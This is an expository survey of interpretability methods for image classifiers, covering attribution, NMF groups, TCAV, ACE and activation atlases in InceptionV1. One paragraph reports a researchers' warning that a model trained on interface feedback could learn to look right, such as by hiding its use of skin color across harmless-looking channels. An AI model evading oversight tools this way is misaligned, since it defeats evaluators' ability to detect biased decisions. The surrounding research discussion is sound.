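The term u_i is used only for position i, s_j is shared across group j, and g[i, j] measures how strongly position i belongs to group j. The notebook uses six groups. Each position still has enough parameters of its own to produce any image. But neighboring images may look alike partly because they share s_j, so a smooth grid is weak evidence that the network's representation is smooth.

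### Attribution by position and by channel

To connect these pictures to the classification, the team estimated the contribution of each neuron to the logit of class c as

R[x, y, z] = a[x, y, z] · ∂S_c/∂a[x, y, z]

The attribution is the activation times the rate at which the logit rises as the activation increases. It estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming that rate stayed constant.

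Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and a layer has only two positions and two channels. With invented numbers, the attributions to "Labrador retriever" might be:

| | Floppy-ear channel | Whisker channel | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cat's head | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 6 × (−0.4) = −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Total for the channel | 2.5 | −3.6 | −1.1 |

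Spatial attribution uses the totals on the right. They show that the dog's head supports the label, but not that the ears there support it while the whiskers count against it. Channel attribution uses the totals at the bottom, which show that floppy ears support the label but not where the ears are.

In the spatial interface, the team computed the attribution of each position to all 1,000 classes and condensed the results into one color per position. Regions that support different classes therefore have different colors on a single map, which a one-class heatmap can't show. Pointing at a position shows the classes it supports most. In the channel interface, each channel appears as its picture from the semantic dictionary, and pointing at it shows a heatmap of its activations over the photograph.

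Max pooling adds noise to gradients, which can give two neighbors with nearly equal activations very different spatial attributions. To reduce this noise, the team divided the gradient within each pooling window in proportion to the activations. If a window contains 5, 3, 2 and 0 and the incoming gradient is 1, ordinary backpropagation gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the modified version gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The team also canceled out a checkerboard pattern. These changes make the attribution maps easier to read, but the maps no longer show the exact gradient of the network that classified the photograph.

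The same formula works between hidden layers. If neuron i is in an earlier layer and neuron j in a later one, the contribution of i to j is

R[i → j] = a_i · ∂a_j/∂a_i

Clicking on the floppy-ear channel shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supports. Attribution to pixels can't trace these intermediate steps. The team noted that layer-to-layer attribution would have been possible without semantic dictionaries, but nobody would have known what the results meant.

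Both totals leave out important information, and there are still hundreds of channels to examine. The team estimated that checking the many channels with slight effects would take a person hours. Using single neurons would preserve both position and channel, but there are far too many to inspect. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a later approach to this problem, which computes a separate attribution map for each concept, such as the fur, snout and eyes that contribute to "dog".

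### Neuron groups

Many neurons in a layer respond together, and many others hardly respond at all to a given photograph. The team therefore looked for a few groups that could replace the thousands of separate numbers. It flattened the activation cube into a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UV, with every entry of U and V at least 0

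This is non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. Each row of V is a mixture of channels, and the matching column of U gives the strength of that mixture at each position.

Take three positions (a dog's ear, the dog's back and a cat's face) and three channels (floppy ears, fur and whiskers). The activations might be

A = [4 2 0; 2 1 0; 0 1 3]

where semicolons separate the rows. Two groups reproduce this exactly:

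U = [2 0; 1 0; 0 1] and V = [2 1 0; 0 1 3]

The first group combines floppy ears and fur in a ratio of 2 to 1, and is twice as strong at the dog's ear as on its back. The second combines fur and whiskers and appears only at the cat's face. The fur channel belongs to both groups, which the earlier ways of dividing the cube did not allow. If the fur activation at the dog's ear were 3 instead of 2, no two groups could reproduce the matrix exactly, and the factorization would lose some of the difference between the dog's ear and its back.

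For mixed4d, six groups reduce 103,488 activations to 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers. The viewer only has to look at six pictures and six heatmaps. The group's pictures come from maximizing the mixture of channels in each row of V, and its contribution to a class is the sum of its activations times their gradients. On a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, the team's code gave these contributions:

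| Group, from left to right in the photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups support "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat", and the two rightmost do the reverse. The third group counts against both labels and the fourth supports both, so they explain less about why one class scored higher than the other.

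The factorization above minimizes the error in the activations, so it suits showing what the network detected. However, it can use a group for a strong response that has no effect on the output and miss a weak response that is decisive. Factoring the gradients is better suited to showing what would change the network's behavior, and factoring the attributions to showing what caused the present output. The team also suggested balancing the three objectives.

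In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Olah and others built a similar interface for a network that had learned to play the video game CoinRun, and tried factoring the attributions. According to their paper, *Understanding RL Vision*, this usually picked out more relevant features than factoring the activations when the number of groups was small. Attributions can be negative, so the team separated the positive and negative parts before applying NMF. They displayed whatever the groups left out as an extra "residual" feature, which often held a significant part of the attribution in frames where the network produced extreme outputs.

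Groups calculated separately for two layers need not match. To make the earlier layer's groups build up to the later layer's, the Google group split each activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups becomes 4 and 2. Factoring these split activations tends to separate uses of the same channel that affect different later groups. The team expected a better method to replace this one.

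NMF requires non-negative activations, which the ReLU guarantees. The Google team found that NMF gave more independent and meaningful groups than methods without this constraint, but published no measurements. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared four such methods on an artificial set of edge detectors that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which allows negative values, recovered all three properties, while NMF recovered none. The result shows that a factorization can miss known structure, but not that NMF was the wrong choice for the Google team, which wanted to summarize one photograph rather than find properties that vary continuously across a layer.

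The groups also apply to only one photograph. Another picture of a Labrador needs a new factorization, and its groups may not correspond to those of the first, so the method can't easily show how the network processes Labradors in general. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by counting, across all the photographs of a class, which channels of InceptionV1 were most active and which earlier channels influenced them most. Its graph for the tench, a fish, includes a feature for hands holding a fish, similar to the arms in the Google group's dumbbell images.

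### A grammar of interfaces

The team proposed a way to describe all these displays so that designers could compare the options systematically. An interface is a set of elements, each with five properties: content, style, layers, atoms and operations. The content is what the element displays, such as activations or attributions, and the style is how it displays that content, for example as feature visualizations or as an ordinary chart. The element covers one or more layers, which the designer breaks into atoms such as positions, channels or groups. Operations filter the content or transfer it to different atoms.

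| | Traditional saliency map | Comparison of two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Attribution | Activations and attribution |
| Style | Heatmap | Feature visualizations, with a heatmap on demand |
| Layers | Input | Mixed4d |
| Atoms | Pixels | Channels |
| Operations | Select one class | Keep the channels that matter for either class; show positions when the user points at one |

The right-hand column describes the article's opening figure, which helps a reader judge why the network preferred "Labrador retriever" to "tiger cat" or the reverse. Changing one entry gives another possible interface. For instance, replacing channels with NMF groups would shorten the list of pictures but make it specific to one photograph.

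The grammar also suggested interfaces that nobody had built. Koh and Liang had published a method in 2017 for estimating how training examples influence a prediction. An interface that treated training photographs as another layer could show which of them had done most to make the floppy-ear detectors respond, or to make those detectors support "Labrador retriever".

Adding the network's weights would let people act on a network as well as inspect it. The team imagined people giving feedback on how a model reaches a decision, which training could use to reward right decisions made for the right reasons. This might help with problems such as subtle discrimination, which an evaluator could overlook in the outputs. Backpropagation works through nearly all the techniques in the article, so such training is technically possible.

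The team warned that training a model on evaluators' feedback from the interface could backfire, because it would optimize the model to look right in the interface. Suppose evaluators penalize a model whenever the display shows that a person's skin color contributed to a decision. The model could satisfy them by no longer using skin color, or by spreading the same information over many channels whose pictures look harmless. An interface that is accurate enough for studying an ordinary network might therefore fail once training depends on it.

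### Do neurons keep their meaning?

The article also discusses whether semantic dictionaries are reliable. They assume that a neuron means much the same thing in every photograph and that its picture represents this meaning accurately. The team wrote that both assumptions seem to hold for many neurons in InceptionV1, citing its 2017 checks with optimized images, dataset examples and the diversity term.

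"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledged that some neurons lack a single consistent meaning, such as those that respond to both cats and cars. If a dictionary has one fixed picture for such a neuron, it could show a cat when the photograph contains only a car. The team suggested showing several diverse pictures, or replacing the neurons with other directions in activation space. The paper did not count how many neurons have a consistent meaning, and the approach may work less well on networks whose neurons are harder to interpret than InceptionV1's. The team also argued that an imperfect detector can still be useful and that its mistakes can be informative.

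Experiments with people support replacing neurons with other directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 participants nine photographs that strongly activated either a neuron or an NMF direction, next to nine contrasting ones. Participants then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first set, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In an experiment with ResNet50 where the two sets of photographs had matching subjects, participants were right 85.1 percent of the time for NMF directions and 76.2 percent for neurons. For VGG16, the figures were 81.5 and 77.1 percent.

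Colin and colleagues suspected that participants could still solve some trials by recognizing the subject instead of the feature. Unlike the Google group, they used photographs instead of generated pictures, and calculated each set of directions from 300 photographs instead of one. Their results are good evidence that NMF directions are easier to recognize than neurons, but weaker evidence about the groups that the Google researchers calculated for single images.

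### Can attribution be trusted?

The team's second question was whether attribution makes sense at all. Dividing an output among its inputs assumes that each has an effect of its own, but the effect of one neuron can depend on another. Let a and b be the activations of a floppy-ear channel and a snout channel, and let the logit be

S = max(0, a + b − 3)

If both activations are 2, the logit is 1. Both gradients are 1, so the formula gives each channel an attribution of 2, and the total is four times the actual logit. If the channels are added one after the other instead, the attribution depends on the order. When the ear comes first, the logit stays at 0 until the snout is added, so the snout gets all the credit, and in the opposite order the ear gets it. Researchers call attribution path-dependent for this reason.

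The team thought that an interface could show how much the attribution depends on the path. It also argued that this dependence is small between adjacent layers, where the mapping is almost linear. But the interfaces also connect distant layers, and even a single block of InceptionV1 is two convolutional layers deep. For distant layers, the team relied on its experience that attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions from pixels.

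Qiqi Yan, one of the article's reviewers, soon helped test the formula on the same network. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) pointed out that the formula can also give a channel too little credit. If a channel's effect stops growing once its activation reaches 1, the gradient and the attribution are both zero at an activation of 2, even if removing the channel would change the output. They proposed a measure called conductance, which adds up gradients over a series of images between a black image and the photograph to calculate how much of the change in the output passes through each channel.

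The team then removed channels from InceptionV1 one at a time, using 100 photographs, and compared the drop in the logit with each method's scores. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. A semantic dictionary sorted by activation is therefore a poor guide to what influenced the label. The team regarded the 0.92 as partly an artifact, because removing a single channel is much like measuring a gradient.

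In a second test, the team used each method to choose channels, then trained a simple classifier on those channels to distinguish five classes. With five channels, accuracy averaged 57 percent for activation times gradient and 69 percent for conductance. With 20 channels, the figures were 84 and 88 percent. Activation times gradient therefore seems adequate for finding the channels that matter in one photograph, but other methods are better at finding channels that characterize a class.

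Hilton's team replaced the formula with integrated gradients, the method on which conductance is based. It averages the gradient as all the activations rise together from zero, then multiplies that average by each final activation. In the example above, the logit rises only in the last quarter of this path, so the average gradient is 0.25. Each channel therefore gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the logit of 1.

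The team also tested its interface by editing the network. It changed the weights so that later layers ignored the direction that the interface associated with buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the network failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures from other causes barely changed. The network had therefore used this direction to avoid buzzsaws. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them, so it must also have detected buzzsaws in ways that the interface did not show.

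Some attributions in *Understanding RL Vision* also had surprising signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the next. Hilton's team suggested that when features always occur together, the network can divide their combined effect between them arbitrarily. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level and should together raise the predicted chance of success by 2 percent, the network could assign 1 percent to each, or 3 percent to coins and −1 percent to walls. The prediction would be the same, but a user would draw different conclusions about walls.

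### Tests with users

The Google group described its interfaces as speculative and did not report a user study. Later studies tested related explanations. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated how easily they could find a meaning in an image classifier's concepts. Concepts that had scored 2.5 or less out of 5 from example images alone scored higher when volunteers also saw attribution maps, especially in earlier layers. Some of the rise could be chance, because concepts chosen for low scores tend to score higher when rated again. A higher rating also doesn't prove that the volunteers found the right meaning.

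In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more directly. They asked 240 participants which attributes of an image a classifier relied on and compared their answers with the truth. Participants who only compared various images with the classifier's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations.

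## Testing for human-named concepts at the same lab

The Google group's interfaces show pictures of what a network detects, and viewers have to name them. Been Kim, another researcher at Google Brain, led a team that started with an idea people already have, such as "striped", and tested whether a network's output depends on it. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) called the project a "translator for humans".

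The program's central method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which came out in the same month as *Feature Visualization*, and presented it at a conference in 2018. Like the Google group, they were dissatisfied with saliency maps. Each map covers one photograph, so finding out whether ears matter for "cat" requires looking through many maps and judging each by eye. Users also can't choose which concept a map tests.

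### From example images to a direction

TCAV tests one concept, one class and one layer at a time. For stripes and zebras, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect images of striped things. For some concepts, 30 results from an image search were enough.
2. Collect a set of random images for comparison.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of the chosen layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped images and scaled to a length of 1.
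5. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra logit rises for a small step in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations for the photograph, h is the zebra logit as a function of those activations, and ∇h is its gradient. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

The directions in *Feature Visualization* mix the channels, whereas v has a separate entry for each channel at each position, or 103,488 entries for mixed4d. The direction for "striped" can therefore depend on where the stripes were in the example images.

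### The score for five images

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Striped images tend to raise the first and lower the second, and the classifier gives v = (0.8, −0.6). The last column uses a second direction, (0.6, −0.8), from a rerun with different random images. All the numbers are invented.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S, first run | S, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
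| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | −0.04 |

In the first run, S is positive for four of the five photographs, so the score is 0.8. Photograph 4 counts no more than photograph 5, although the logit for photograph 4 is 75 times as sensitive. In the second run, S turns negative for photograph 5 and the score drops to 0.6. Kim's team noted that one could also use a measure that accounts for the size of S.

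S measures sensitivity, so a photograph can count towards the score even if it contains no stripes. The channel attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it depends on how strongly the network detected the feature in that photograph.

### The significance test

Any set of images produces a direction, even a meaningless set. With 60 images and 103,488 activations, a flat surface can almost always separate any two groups of the images. Two random groups therefore also give a "concept", and its score for one class could be high by chance.

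Scores from two random groups of images should average 0.5 over many repetitions, because swapping the groups reverses the direction and the sign of every S, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, and both orders are equally likely. Kim's team trained the direction for each real concept many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. They kept the concept only if a two-sided t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, using a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. The test filtered out "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in mixed4a. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was the most important concept for zebras.

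A concept can pass the test even if it matters little. If single runs vary by about 0.1, the average of 500 independent runs is accurate to about 0.005, so an average of 0.52 would pass. The test also can't show that the direction represents only stripes. If most of the striped images are of animals, the direction may also reflect fur in all 500 runs.

To separate related concepts, the team often replaced the random images with images of the alternatives. For example, training on striped images against a mixture of dotted and meshed ones gives a direction that distinguishes stripes from those textures.

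### Dumbbells, captions and eye scans

Kim's team used TCAV to check the *Inceptionism* claim about dumbbells and arms. Using 30 search results for each concept, they found that "arms" was more important to InceptionV1's dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. This supports the claim that arms raise the dumbbell score, but not that the network needs them to recognize a dumbbell.

TCAV also detected associations that aren't in the class labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the method confirmed an earlier finding that a network associated ping-pong balls with a particular race.

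To check TCAV against a roughly known answer, the team trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions were always correct for one network and partly or wholly random for the others. The team then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had relied on the caption or the object. All four recognized cabs mainly from the object, and the TCAV score was higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the object also rose.

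The team then showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the object and the caption were. Their ratings were right only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against relying on those saliency maps alone. It is weaker evidence that people would do better with TCAV, because the workers never used it and the experimenters knew in advance which two concepts to compare.

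The team also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a relatively high score for grade 1, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

### Two ways to explain "zebra"

TCAV and the Google group's interfaces offer different kinds of explanation for why a network outputs "zebra". With TCAV, a researcher collects images of stripes, dots and zigzags and gets a score for each pattern across the whole zebra class. With *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a researcher takes one zebra photograph, finds the channels that contributed most to the zebra logit, and looks at their feature visualizations. These might show stripes, or things the researcher hadn't thought of, such as ears or dry grass.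 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between research that looks for the role of a given component and research that looks for the components that fill a given role.

TCAV can't find the dry grass unless someone thinks to collect images of it. According to the survey, concept-based methods find only what researchers are already looking for and can define well enough to gather data. TCAV needs examples rather than a word, so a user could test for something that has no name, but someone has to notice it first.

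The channel pictures have a different weakness in that they can miss a concept spread across many channels. A network could store "striped" as a slight change in hundreds of channels, none of which has a picture that looks striped. A direction that combines those channels could still detect the concept. Viewers may also read familiar concepts into the pictures when the network uses unfamiliar ones.

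Kim has since moved closer to the Google group's view that existing words can't fully describe what a network learns. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose new words for the machines' concepts. If a neuron distinguishes positive from negative reviews, they argue, calling it a "sentiment neuron" makes it easy for researchers to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that it probably differs in ways they haven't discovered.

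### Shared code and reviewers

The two research programs developed side by side and used each other's work. Kim's team used activation maximization to check that a direction, which started with a human label, represented the intended concept. They generated images that maximized the direction, using DeepDream code from Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert. The images for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled those things.

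The check is useful but easy to pass, because the viewer knows what the image is supposed to show. The team also sorted photographs by how closely their activations matched a direction, which can reveal whether the direction captured something unintended. When they sorted striped images by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

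Kim and colleagues cited *Feature Visualization* and thanked the three for their code. They also thanked "Christopher", presumably Olah, for showing them early work on attribution to meaningful channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cites TCAV as similar work from the same period that attributes outputs to learned combinations of channels. Kim's co-author Justin Gilmer was that article's acting editor at Distill, and another co-author, Martin Wattenberg, gave detailed feedback on it. Kim later co-authored a critique of feature visualization.

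### Automatic concept discovery

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts in the photographs of a class and then scores them with TCAV, so nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. Ghorbani was an intern at Google Brain, and Kim was a co-author.

ACE takes 50 photographs of a class and cuts up each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches. The resulting 7,250 patches range from small areas of texture to large parts of objects. The method enlarges each patch to the input size of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, records the network's activations in a late layer, and uses them to group the patches into 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 patches nearest the center of each cluster and discards clusters that are too small or come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster serves as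 the set of example images for one concept, which people then name if they can.

The team applied this to 100 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The team looked at 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48. A user of TCAV might have tested the ball and the court without thinking of jerseys. For "police van", the tires and the police logo were important, while the asphalt was not.

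In a test, 30 participants identified the odd patch out 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent of the time for hand-labeled concepts. They agreed less on names. On average, 56 percent described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

To test whether the concepts were enough for the network to recognize a class, the team pasted patches of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including "zebra", the network gave the intended label to more than 80 percent of these collages. It could therefore recognize a zebra from patches of skin without the animal's shape. This adds to the TCAV result, which shows only that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit.

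ACE is also limited to concepts that appear as patches of an image, which excludes abstract ones such as symmetry or the number of objects. Some clusters made little sense to people, although none of these ranked among the five most important concepts of a class. Others looked like duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The team couldn't tell whether the network treats these as different concepts or the clustering had split a single concept.

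### How reliable are concept directions?

TCAV scores can change noticeably when a user draws new random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, write that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the score stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline images like photograph 5 in the table, where S is so close to zero that a tiny change in direction can reverse its sign. They advise splitting the random images into several sets and averaging the scores. Averaging ten runs of 200 images, for example, should give a steadier score than one run of 2,000.

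Averaging doesn't help if the direction represents the wrong thing. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave a high score to "red" as well as to "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, whatever their color, so it probably wasn't using red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had become similar because the two appeared together in training.

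The result also depends on the layer tested. In ResNet50, "striped" appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but the network seemed insensitive to it in earlier layers. Nicolson's team recommends testing several layers and checking how similar the directions for related concepts are.

Misleading correlations can also come from the images used for the test. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin cancer classifier on photographs that never contained a timestamp, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They tested it on sets of photographs in which timestamps often appeared together with another added mark that the classifier had learned to use. With Kim's type of concept direction, the timestamp received between 0.5 and 11 percent of the total importance, depending on the set. With the team's own method, which considers all the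 concepts together, it received less than 1 percent.

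## Activation atlases, 2019

On 6 March 2019, a team from Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, also known as *Activation Atlas*, which describes a way to survey a whole layer. TCAV, by contrast, tests one concept at a time, and the interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explain one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activation vectors from a million photographs, turned averages of them into pictures, and arranged the pictures on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Ian Johnson inspired the original idea, and Shan Carter ran most of the experiments.

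The team wanted to show combinations of neurons because a network rarely uses a neuron on its own. They compared neurons to letters, since people learn less about English from its letters than from its words. Activation grids already showed combinations, but each grid covers one photograph, and a person can't look through a million grids.

In 2014 Andrej Karpathy had made another kind of overview by arranging photographs according to their activations in a network. Photographs with similar activations end up next to each other, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. An activation atlas uses a similar arrangement but shows feature visualizations instead of photographs.

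### Building an atlas

For mixed4c, which has 512 channels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1. From each one, keep the activation vector at a single random position, avoiding the edges of the image. This gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Estimate how much each vector contributed to each of the 1,000 logits, by multiplying activations by gradients as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.
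3. Give each vector a place on a flat map with UMAP or t-SNE. These algorithms try to keep vectors that are close together in the 512-dimensional space close together on the map, at the cost of distorting longer distances.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Generate an image for each average.
6. Average the contributions to the logits in each cell, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

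The team could also size each picture by the number of vectors in its cell. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, and that making an atlas took several minutes to several hours.

The notebook *Simple Activation Atlas*, published with the article, uses 100,000 vectors and a grid of 20×20 cells, an average of 250 vectors per cell. It leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank. It sets UMAP to compare vectors by the angle between them, so two image patches with the same mixture of features count as similar even if one activates the features more strongly.

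The label on a cell names a class that the cell's vectors support on average, so the picture does not necessarily contain that object. In early layers the labels are close to arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class until the network combines it with its surroundings.

### An objective that favors direction

To visualize a direction, the group had normally maximized the dot product h·v. Here v is the cell's average vector, and h is the activation vector of the image that the optimization is changing. The dot product grows when h points in the right direction, but also when h simply gets longer. For the atlas, the team multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which depends only on the angle:

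(h·v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

With n = 0 this is the ordinary dot product, and larger values of n put more weight on the angle.

Suppose v = (1, 0), so the cell represents only the first channel. One candidate image has activations h₁ = (4, 4), and another has h₂ = (3, 0). The first image activates that channel more strongly, but it activates the unrelated second channel equally strongly, so its cosine similarity with v is 0.71, compared with 1 for the second image.

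| | h₁ = (4, 4) | h₂ = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 4 | 3 |
| n = 1 | 2.83 | 3 |
| n = 4 | 1 | 3 |

The plain dot product gives a higher score to the image with the unrelated feature, and multiplying by the cosine once reverses the order. The notebook uses n = 4. The cosine factor matters more for an atlas than for a picture of a single neuron, because each cell is meant to show a particular mixture of channels.

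The team also whitened the activation space, rescaling it so that channels that usually respond together no longer dominate. In the notebook, they did this by multiplying v by the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly each pair of channels is active together. For two channels with the matrix [1 0.8; 0.8 1], an average vector of (1, 0.5) becomes about (1.67, −0.83). Activating the second channel now lowers the image's score, because its average activation of 0.5 is below the 0.8 expected alongside an activation of 1 in the first channel. The picture therefore emphasizes what distinguishes the cell from the rest of the layer. Carter's team found that whitening can improve the images but wrote that they did not yet fully understand why.

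### A tour of mixed4c

Mixed4c is a layer about halfway through InceptionV1. The top left of its atlas has pictures resembling animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Further down, the pictures show fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet standing on various kinds of ground. Below the feet, they show only floors, sand and rock, with labels such as "doormat", "ant" and "sandbar".

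The sand then gives way to beaches and open water. Many of these cells are labeled as sea animals, such as "starfish" and "stingray", although no animal is visible. "Hippopotamus" and "lakeside" are mixed in with them, so the layer seems to barely distinguish lakes from oceans. The labels suggest that the network uses water as evidence for the animals that live in it, much as it used arms as evidence for dumbbells.

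The other side of the map has patterns that resemble text, which would help with classes such as "menu" and "book jacket". People appear above them. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the labels name things that people wear, hold or do, including "bow tie", "flute" and "basketball". Skin color varies little across these pictures, and the team suspected that this reflects the training photographs. Round fruits lie nearby, arranged mostly by color.

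Some properties change gradually across the map. The team traced one path through the fruit, along which the number and size of the fruits change, and another through the people, which goes from a single person to a crowd. Along a path through the plants, the foliage becomes more blurred. The network might use blur to estimate an animal's size, since a close-up of an insect has a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey.

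The team chose these paths after seeing the two-dimensional map and did not know what the corresponding routes look like in the 512-dimensional space. A smooth path on the map could cross a region that no real activation vector occupies.

### From sand and water to "sandbar"

Atlases of successive layers show broad regions splitting into narrower ones. Mixed4a has a vague mammal-like area. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with fruit and other food between them, and in later layers each group spreads into what the team called "peninsulas". The cells that support "cabbage" show only general textures in mixed3b. In mixed4c they show leaves that could belong to any plant, and in mixed5b they show leaves curling into a ball.

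Features also merge. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells, both of which strongly support "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single picture contains both. Merging fits the network's design, because each position in mixed5b draws on a larger area of the photograph and on combinations of earlier features. But a cell containing some vectors for sand and others for water would also produce a mixed picture. Visualizing a few of the cell's vectors separately would distinguish the two explanations.

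To study one class, the team made pictures that contributed less to that class's logit more transparent. For "fireboat", the visible parts of the mixed5b atlas closely match the class itself. In mixed4d, the second-to-last mixed4 block, support for the class comes from separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The article summarizes this as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'".

The window area supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so windows alone would point to the wrong class. Water supports "fireboat" and buildings support "streetcar", so the surroundings distinguish the two. The team said it picked these examples to keep the explanation short.

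The contributions are more reliable in mixed5b than in mixed4d. Only averages and weighted sums follow mixed5b, so the attribution formula is exact there, apart from the constant bias. From mixed4d, the formula is only a linear approximation of several more layers. The recipe for a fireboat is therefore a plausible reading of the map, but the team did not test it by removing the water or the crane.

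### Comparing two classes

A class activation atlas includes only the vectors that matter for one class and lays them out again, because fading the irrelevant cells in the full atlas leaves the relevant ones scattered. For these smaller collections, the team generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP, perhaps because the data were sparser.

The choice of filter determines which vectors count as relevant to a class. One filter keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. For "snorkel", this leaves ocean scenes and colorful masks but omits the fish that often appear with snorkelers, because fish support some other class more. The team therefore also filtered by the size of a vector's contribution to the chosen class, even if it contributed more to another. Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), gives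 further examples. The atlas for "ibex" has horns and brown fur but also rocky hillsides, and the one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

The team compared two classes by placing each vector horizontally according to the difference between its contributions to the two logits, and using t-SNE to group similar vectors vertically. Features near the left or right edge favor one class over the other, and those in the middle favor neither.

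In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes appear on the snorkel side. Something round, shiny and metallic appears on the scuba side, and it also strongly supports "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a picture on the shark side resembles a baseball, and "baseball" is the class it supports most. The ball's red stitching looks somewhat like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

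Carter's team called such detectors "multi-use" features, meaning that they respond to very different things that look alike. They are a kind of polysemantic feature, but the resemblance explains why they respond to different things. Comparing "frying pan" with "wok" revealed a different problem. Noodles in an image make the label "wok" more likely, probably because more of the training photographs of woks contained noodles. The detector may be recognizing noodles correctly, and the mistake is treating them as evidence about the pan.

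### Pasting a baseball next to a whale

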